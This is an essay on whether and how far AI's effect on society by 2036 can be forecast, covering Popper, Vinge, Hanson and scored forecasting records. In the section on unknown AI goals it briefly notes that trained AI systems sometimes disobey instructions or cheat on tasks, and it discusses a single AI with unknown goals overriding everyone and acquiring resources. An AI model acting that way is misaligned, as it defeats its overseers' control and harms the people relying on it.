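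The age structure of the population is the hardest of these to change. A surge in births from 2027 onwards would add only children by 2036, and migration changes a large country's age structure gradually. Faster medical progress would keep more old people alive, but new treatments would have to reach patients before they changed the totals much. A severe pandemic could change the numbers much faster.

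AI might not change these numbers but still make them less useful. A pensions official cares about the ratio of working-age people to people over 65 because workers' wages pay for pensions. If AI did much of the work in 2036, that ratio could match the official's forecast exactly while the money available for pensions depended mainly on who owned the AI systems and how governments taxed them.

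## Whether superhuman AI makes the future unpredictable in principle

Some writers on superhuman AI claim that beyond some point nobody could forecast human affairs any better than by guessing, however good the evidence and methods. Two arguments bear on this claim. One, from the philosopher Karl Popper, is about knowledge in general and would apply even if nobody ever built an AI system. The other, from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is about minds greater than ours.

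### Popper on future knowledge

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws by which history must unfold. He called this approach historicism, and in the preface he claimed to refute it on purely logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the five steps, which are roughly these:

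1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, which aims at such a science, therefore fails.

Most people would agree that knowledge influences history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

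The argument depends mainly on Popper's claim that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, because we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his reasoning was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere. The conclusion of that proof is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If the proof is sound, a superhuman AI couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

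Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such things. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody can know the answers to questions they can't answer, when the students might in fact know every answer. This is a fair objection to Popper's claim of logical necessity, but it hardly helps a forecaster, because the article grants that the future will probably bring discoveries nobody anticipated, as the past did.

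Forecasters can know a good deal about a discovery before anyone makes it. A mathematician can estimate the chance that somebody will prove a conjecture by 2036, even though nobody can write out the first proof in advance, because writing it out would prove the conjecture. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

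Forecasters can also predict the rate of progress without predicting the specific advances. Someone who extended METR's trend in early 2025 would have correctly expected AI to handle longer tasks in 2026, without knowing which new training methods would make this possible. Forecasters can predict limits too. Unless present physics is wrong, no discovery will produce a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in.

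Popper said his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it, and that social scientists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. For example, the growth equation predicts that fully automated AI research will speed itself up if r is above 1 and nothing else limits it.

But knowing the rate of discovery is of limited use when a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. A forecaster in 1930 who knew how many physics papers would appear by 1945 would still not have known about nuclear fission. Popper's argument matters more if AI speeds up research, because a century of discoveries by 2036, for example, would affect much more of what a forecaster wants to predict. The difference is one of degree, however. The argument also applied in 1957, and it gives no reason to expect a date after which all prediction fails.

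### Vinge's argument about greater minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than ours, which would make progress much faster and probably create still greater intelligence. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

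Vinge's idea grew out of his fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, opens with a passage in which Vinge recalls once trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993, Vinge thought that more and more science fiction writers felt an opaque wall across the future.

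The 1993 essay doesn't explain why greater intelligence should be unpredictable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the usual reason in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog. On this view, nobody can foresee the actions of a superhuman mind without being "at least that smart". The full argument then has three premises:

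1. Technology will create intelligence greater than human intelligence.
2. That intelligence will then determine the course of events.
3. Nobody can predict what an intelligence will do without being at least as intelligent.

If all three are true, people cannot predict the course of events once such an intelligence exists.

Vinge himself was unsure that anyone would create superhuman intelligence. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas by email, he ranked several outcomes by likelihood. He put a very sudden takeoff first. He put no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software.

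In the same debate, the economist Robin Hanson questioned how much events would speed up with greater intelligence. He noted that growth had accelerated over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that there might not yet be enough computing power to make a difference. Even a superhuman AI would need time to build things and run experiments, so it wouldn't determine everything at once.

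The premise about prediction is true of individual actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers, who were much weaker players, therefore couldn't predict its moves without a computer. But Vinge's conclusion also requires that someone who can't predict a mind's actions can't predict the results of those actions.

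### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns.

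*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precisely. Suppose you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has found something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it drew a bad one by chance.

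People can therefore forecast the result by knowing what the moves are meant to achieve, without forecasting each move. A chess program's victory becomes easier to predict as the program gets stronger, even though its next move becomes harder to predict. Similarly, if a superhuman AI were trying to eliminate a disease and had the means to do it, people could predict that the disease would disappear without knowing the treatment.

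Greater intelligence may also make no difference in a very simple setting. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superhuman player would have no better moves to find.

### When nobody knows the goal

Yudkowsky's reply to Vinge depends on knowing what the other mind wants. He can predict the result of the chess game because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win. To predict where the ride will end, the passenger must know that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. In chess, the rules define success, but we have no comparable way to know the goals of a future AI system. Developers shape today's systems mostly through training, and the trained systems sometimes disobey instructions or cheat on tasks.

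You can predict much less from someone's skill if you don't know their goal. Suppose you give Kasparov a 90% chance of beating Mr. G if he tries to win, and no chance if he tries to lose. If you think he is equally likely to try either, you should give him a 45% chance of winning. Even if you knew he could always get the result he wanted, that would only rise to 50%. More skill can also make a result less predictable. If you don't know where a driver wants to go, it is easier to predict where you'll end up if he can't start the car than if he knows every road.

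Knowing the goals of superhuman AI systems wouldn't always be enough to predict the outcome. If Kasparov played an exact copy of himself, you would know what both players wanted but have little idea who would win. A world with several superhuman AI systems of similar ability and conflicting goals might be unpredictable in the same way.

A superhuman AI's behaviour may be partly predictable even when its goal is unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* imagines people finding a huge, well-designed alien machine and recognising that its superconducting cables carry energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy is for. This example relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals call for the same means. Someone might therefore predict that a superhuman AI would acquire energy and computing hardware whatever its goal. But an AI whose goal was to leave decisions to people might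 acquire very little, and even a correct prediction would not show what the AI would do with its resources.

Finney argued more modestly that we might predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour, even if superhuman minds were as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. People often take that comparison to mean that we couldn't understand such minds at all, but Finney pointed out that insects cope with humans fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches thrive in our houses. Their instincts contain a crude model of us that works for the few things it covers.

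The analogy is less reassuring than it seems, because insects evolved their instincts over a long time among large animals, while people have no experience of superhuman AI. Even a butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals doesn't protect it from insecticide. Similarly, a simple rule about superhuman AI might work for years and then fail in the case that mattered most.

### Three schools that can conflict

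People often use "singularity" for a mixture of claims, some of which contradict the claim that the future is unpredictable. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky separates three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. |
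| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. | The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level. |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who uses Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computer hardware, to predict 2099. If superhuman AI arrives before then, the event horizon school would say that nobody can predict what it will do, and the intelligence explosion school would say that progress will be far ahead of the old curve. However, the strong claim about an intelligence explosion is a prediction about superhuman minds,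 so it contradicts the view that they are absolutely unpredictable.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to apply the claims to different periods. Vinge did this when he used the steady improvement of hardware to predict when the Singularity would come, and then said that our models would fail once it did. This works best if the boundary between the periods is sharp. But if AI takes over research gradually, growth may depart from its old trend before any machine is superhuman, and forecasters could adjust their models as they watch it change.

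For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. One, at a leading AI company, defended the word "singularity" by saying, "I view it as an event horizon." In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The researcher said they couldn't see what it would look like to have built something that improved itself so quickly, but they did predict the path up to that point, from a model that is really good at coding to one that is superhuman at machine learning research.

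The remark is an honest account of the limits of one expert's foresight, but it isn't evidence that nobody could see further. The expert also attributed those limits to the speed of improvement, whereas Vinge's barrier depends on intelligence. Speed alone shortens the forecast horizon without reducing it to zero.

### Hanson's forecast of a world of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson used mostly standard economics and other social science to forecast a world that many people would consider unpredictable. He assumed that engineers would learn to scan human brains and run working copies of them on computers before anyone found another way to build human-level AI. He called these copies ems, short for emulations.

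Hanson's best-known conclusion is that competition would drive wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. If an em can earn $50,000 a year and the computer that runs it costs $5,000 a year, making another copy is very profitable, and people will keep making copies until the wage falls to about $5,000. Total economic output could still grow enormously, and Hanson thought it might double every month or so.

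This only requires ems to respond to wages and costs as people do, which is plausible because they are copies of people. It doesn't require predicting what any particular em will think. Vinge's argument hardly applies to ems for the same reason. He distinguished strong superhumanity from weak superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running faster, and in 1998 he described uploaded human minds, in their most conservative form, as only weakly superhuman. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Hanson's book is therefore a good reply to the idea that fast and numerous minds would make all forecasting impossible, but not to Vinge's worry about minds of a different kind.

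The main criticism of the book is that its forecasts depend on its starting assumptions. In late 2026, AI systems that are not copies of anyone's brain can do long computer tasks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If such systems reach human level first, Hanson's reasoning about wages might still apply, because AI workers are also cheap to copy. But his forecasts of how ems would live and organise themselves would lose much of their basis, since they rely on ems having human nature. A long chain of assumptions is also unlikely to be entirely true. Ten independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true.

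However, detailed assumptions are easier to criticise. Hanson complained in 1998 that discussions of the singularity broke up into lists of possibilities, and that no single view got enough critical analysis to make progress. A critic of *The Age of Em* can reject the order in which the technologies arrive and work out which conclusions then fail, but has much less to examine in the claim that everything will be unknowable.

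### What remains of the strong claim

Some things are unpredictable in principle, even without superhuman AI. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by roughly 240 million, and an initial error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. A superhuman AI would face the same limit. However, anyone can predict that the ball will eventually reach the bottom of the machine.

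Vinge's later claim was much weaker than absolute unpredictability. He wrote in 1998 that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and that this did not determine what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson was disappointed, and replied that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. But the weaker claim is easier to defend, because it allows for some predictions.

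The claim that superhuman AI makes the future unpredictable in principle comes closest to being true if one AI system is powerful enough to override everyone else and nobody knows its goals. People could then predict little except that the world would stay within physical limits. Even then, the unpredictability would come from a lack of information about one system. Researchers who learned its goals could predict much more, even if they never understood its methods.

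A forecaster in 2026 also doesn't know whether such a system will exist by 2036. Suppose they put the chance at 20%, and have no idea whether a certain election would take place on schedule if it did. If the system doesn't exist, they are 95% sure that the election will take place on schedule. The overall probability that it will is then at least 76% (95% of 80%) and at most 96% (76% plus the full 20%). Not knowing what would happen if the system existed makes the forecast less precise by 20 percentage points, but it is still far better than a guess.

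## How accurate long-range and AI forecasts have been

Nobody has a scored record of ten-year forecasts about AI's effect on society. The available substitutes are some 25-year forecasts of world politics and a larger number of one- to three-year AI forecasts, which are now old enough to check.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Of all the events they call 70% likely, about 70% should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between the probability f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example:

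- A 90% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- A 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces f, their expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f equals p.

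Good calibration alone can be easy to achieve. If 12% of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, a forecaster who gives every country a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of about 0.106, but hasn't separated the likely cases from the unlikely ones. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score a simple rule would have gotten on the same questions.

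### World politics over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Nobody could check all of them until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 possible border changes and secessions were. Participants counted as experts on a subject if they had worked on it professionally.

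Tetlock chose moderately difficult subjects, borders and nuclear status, which change slowly but do change. They are easier to forecast than who will be the American president in 25 years, but harder than whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. The study compared the forecasters with two rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case a probability equal to the rate at which such changes actually occurred, which no one could have known at the time.

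| Subject and period | Predict no change | Use the true frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

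On nuclear weapons, experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than non-experts' 10-year forecasts. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, so the experts' advantage came almost entirely from better distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Experts' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts.

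On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss something important. Tetlock and his co-authors add that a few questions may be enough to predict proliferation, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it thinks its survival is at stake. There may be no similarly short list of questions for predicting border disputes.

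These results are good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can beat simple rules, but they depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and gave a probability of zero in 65% of their answers. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they picked easy questions in a calm period of history.

They use nuclear war, which the 1997 group also forecast, to illustrate the last problem. Proliferation experts gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, and non-experts gave it 13%. No such war occurred, so the experts scored better, 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts together. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. A record from a quiet period can't show whether people rightly dismissed a disaster or were lucky. The same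 difficulty applies to anyone who has so far scored well by giving low probabilities to sudden change from AI.

Many participants also raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. If an event has a constant 20% chance of happening in any five years, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most participants who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it a lower chance over the longer periods than a constant rate would produce. Averaging participants' answers helped, especially at 25 years, and the average beat most of the individual participants.

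### Why the long-range record is so thin

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for more evidence of this kind on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. He examined past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

Most of the forecasts he found were too vague to judge, and few came with a probability. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a wrong forecast was a bad mistake or a long shot that the forecaster had acknowledged. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasters with, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate.

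Even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if governments or companies stop measuring what it predicts, and a forecast about 2036 leaves ten years for that to happen. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion that year. In April OpenAI dropped the category from its safety framework, so nobody could score the forecasts.

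The early record in AI has the same faults. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI* examined 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether that was in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. These patterns are a reason to doubt that the early forecasters knew much about timing. They are weaker evidence about forecasts made since 2020, because today's forecasters can extend measured trends, and the earlier ones had almost none.

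### A tournament scored after three years

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of their 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to advances that AI later made.

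| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad gives a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. No single result proves much, since events with a 9% probability do happen. The four questions are also related, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models will raise all the scores together. But superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, and both groups erred in the same direction on every question.

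They erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Because the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well.

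Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Extending the trend helps an AI forecaster only modestly, because different starting years give very different trends.

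The correlations between participants' accuracy to mid-2025 and their estimates of the risk from AI and other threats by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, with incentives to share their best reasons, neither side had changed the other's views much.

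### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, most of whom said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than the public.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
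|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
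| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting values, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score soon after the survey began. The median forecast was close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was much further off on the two questions about the wider world. Revenue was almost double the forecast, and only some of that gap is explained by a starting figure that was months out of date. The companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risks to "high", which it did.

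Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The scores therefore don't help us tell which group is right about the following decade. This makes sense if the two groups agree about how benchmark scores will change but disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave a month-by-month account of how AI would develop, with numerical predictions. Early the next year, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded the part about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

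The individual grades vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast.

Some of the grades also depend on choices the graders made. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but the authors consider that a worse indicator because 7 of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly as expected. Task horizons grew at 104% of the forecast pace when compared with the trajectory the authors' model actually implied, but at 66% when compared with a graph they had published, which contained an error. Their least accurate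 forecast, of how much AI speeds up AI research, was wrong mainly because they overestimated how much it already helped in early 2025. METR's trial of that period, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, hadn't yet appeared.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. So the best-known aggressive scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, while the 2022 tournament had greatly underestimated progress. But *AI 2027* was never its authors' median forecast, and they have said that it was faster than that.

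One of them, Kokotajlo, has a longer record. In 2021 he published a description of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the scenario's contributors, calls it remarkably accurate and lists some exceptions. Two events came earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. This is about the best five-year forecast anyone has produced for AI, though people remember it partly because it turned out well, and the person who assessed it was a friendly colleague.

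*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, is harder to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade, and all of these ratings are one commentator's judgement.

Forecasters who work on AI full time have also underestimated the pace of progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer had expected task horizons to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check reliably than on METR's tasks. The ratio now looks closer to 20, and the writer thinks over 100 is plausible.

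### How forecasters changed their minds

Revisions to forecasts are a second kind of evidence, and they are available sooner than outcomes. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who says 50% today and expects to say 70% next month ought to say 70% now. Long runs of revisions in one direction therefore suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly to new evidence, although several surprises in the same direction can also occur in a row.

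AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed published AI researchers about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, they gave this an even chance of happening by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. If nothing unexpected happens in a year, the date should move slightly later, because one of the possible years has passed without the event, so a move of 13 years earlier is large. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical estimate for general AI fell from several decades away in 2020 to less than ten years away in 2025. The people answering had changed in the meantime, which may explain some of that fall.

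Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel also raised their expectations of how much AI will have changed the world by 2040, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

Members of the *AI 2027* group moved their expected dates later during 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved them slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also grown dissatisfied with their method, because nobody knows what task horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

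Then METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

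Within a year, the same people had graded their scenario as too fast and had come to think it was too slow on one important measure. The second judgment depends heavily on one estimate, drawn largely from evidence that outsiders can't see. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that people who revised sharply in November had ignored what the companies were already telling them, and should have changed their forecasts months earlier. If so, their earlier neglect explains the size of the revision as much as the news does.

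### From one year to ten

Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark results are weak evidence of skill at predicting society in 2036. Benchmark forecasters can extend a measured trend and learn within months how wrong they were, but forecasting society also requires predicting how firms, voters and governments will respond. In the 2025 survey, the large misses were already about revenue and public opinion. Much better data is unlikely to arrive soon, because the 2022 tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and will test forecasts made before ChatGPT.

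Whether an intelligence explosion happens by 2036 will also have only one outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60% chance and another gives it 30%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.16 and 0.49 if it happens, and 0.36 and 0.09 if it doesn't. One forecaster will look much better than the other, but a single outcome can't show that either was well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts.

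AI systems might be able to forecast further ahead than people. They can answer thousands of questions, work through far more material than a human forecaster, and consistently calculate how risk accumulates over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with people on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that the best model would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, so the gap may have closed by now.

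But those results come mostly from questions that resolve within weeks or months. Training a system to forecast ten years ahead requires ten-year questions with known answers, and the answers to most old ones are already in current models' training data. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2016 and test it on what came next, but that would measure skill at predicting a decade in which AI did little of the world's research. Tetlock and colleagues suggest practising on simulations, which people can run many times to learn how likely each outcome was. But that would teach forecasters about the simulated world, and might not improve their forecasts of the real one.

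Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much further ahead a better forecaster could predict. On nuclear weapons, expertise lowered the Brier score by about 0.02 and each additional year raised it by about 0.002, so experts could forecast about ten years further ahead than non-experts with the same accuracy. On borders, each additional year raised the score by about 0.005, so the same improvement of 0.02 would have added only four years.

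## What experts disagree about and why evidence has not settled it

As of late 2026, forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, and they describe very different events, some of which are not clearly defined. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but never defined AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. The table below gives recent forecasts from people who defined their terms. Dates are medians unless otherwise noted.

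| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
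| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes tests of conversation, language puzzles and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system passes a two-hour conversation test, assembles a model car, and does very well on exam questions and programming problems | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
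| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI: outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. Someone who accepted both that figure and the institute's median date of 2050 would put only about 40% on AGI by 2050, so their overall median would be later than that.

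Several of these forecasts could be right at the same time. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and AGI, by the institute's definition, in 2050. But then AI that outperformed the world's best AI researchers would take another 23 years to outperform leading professionals at most other office work. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion would find that very hard to believe, so differing definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts.

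Another part of the disagreement comes from when the forecasts were made. Only the AI Futures forecasters had seen METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and the AI Impacts survey is three years old. Forecasts can change a lot in much less time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The update defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

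That revision depended on judgment as well as data. New measurements led Kokotajlo to expect task horizons to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Because a new model had impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the task horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

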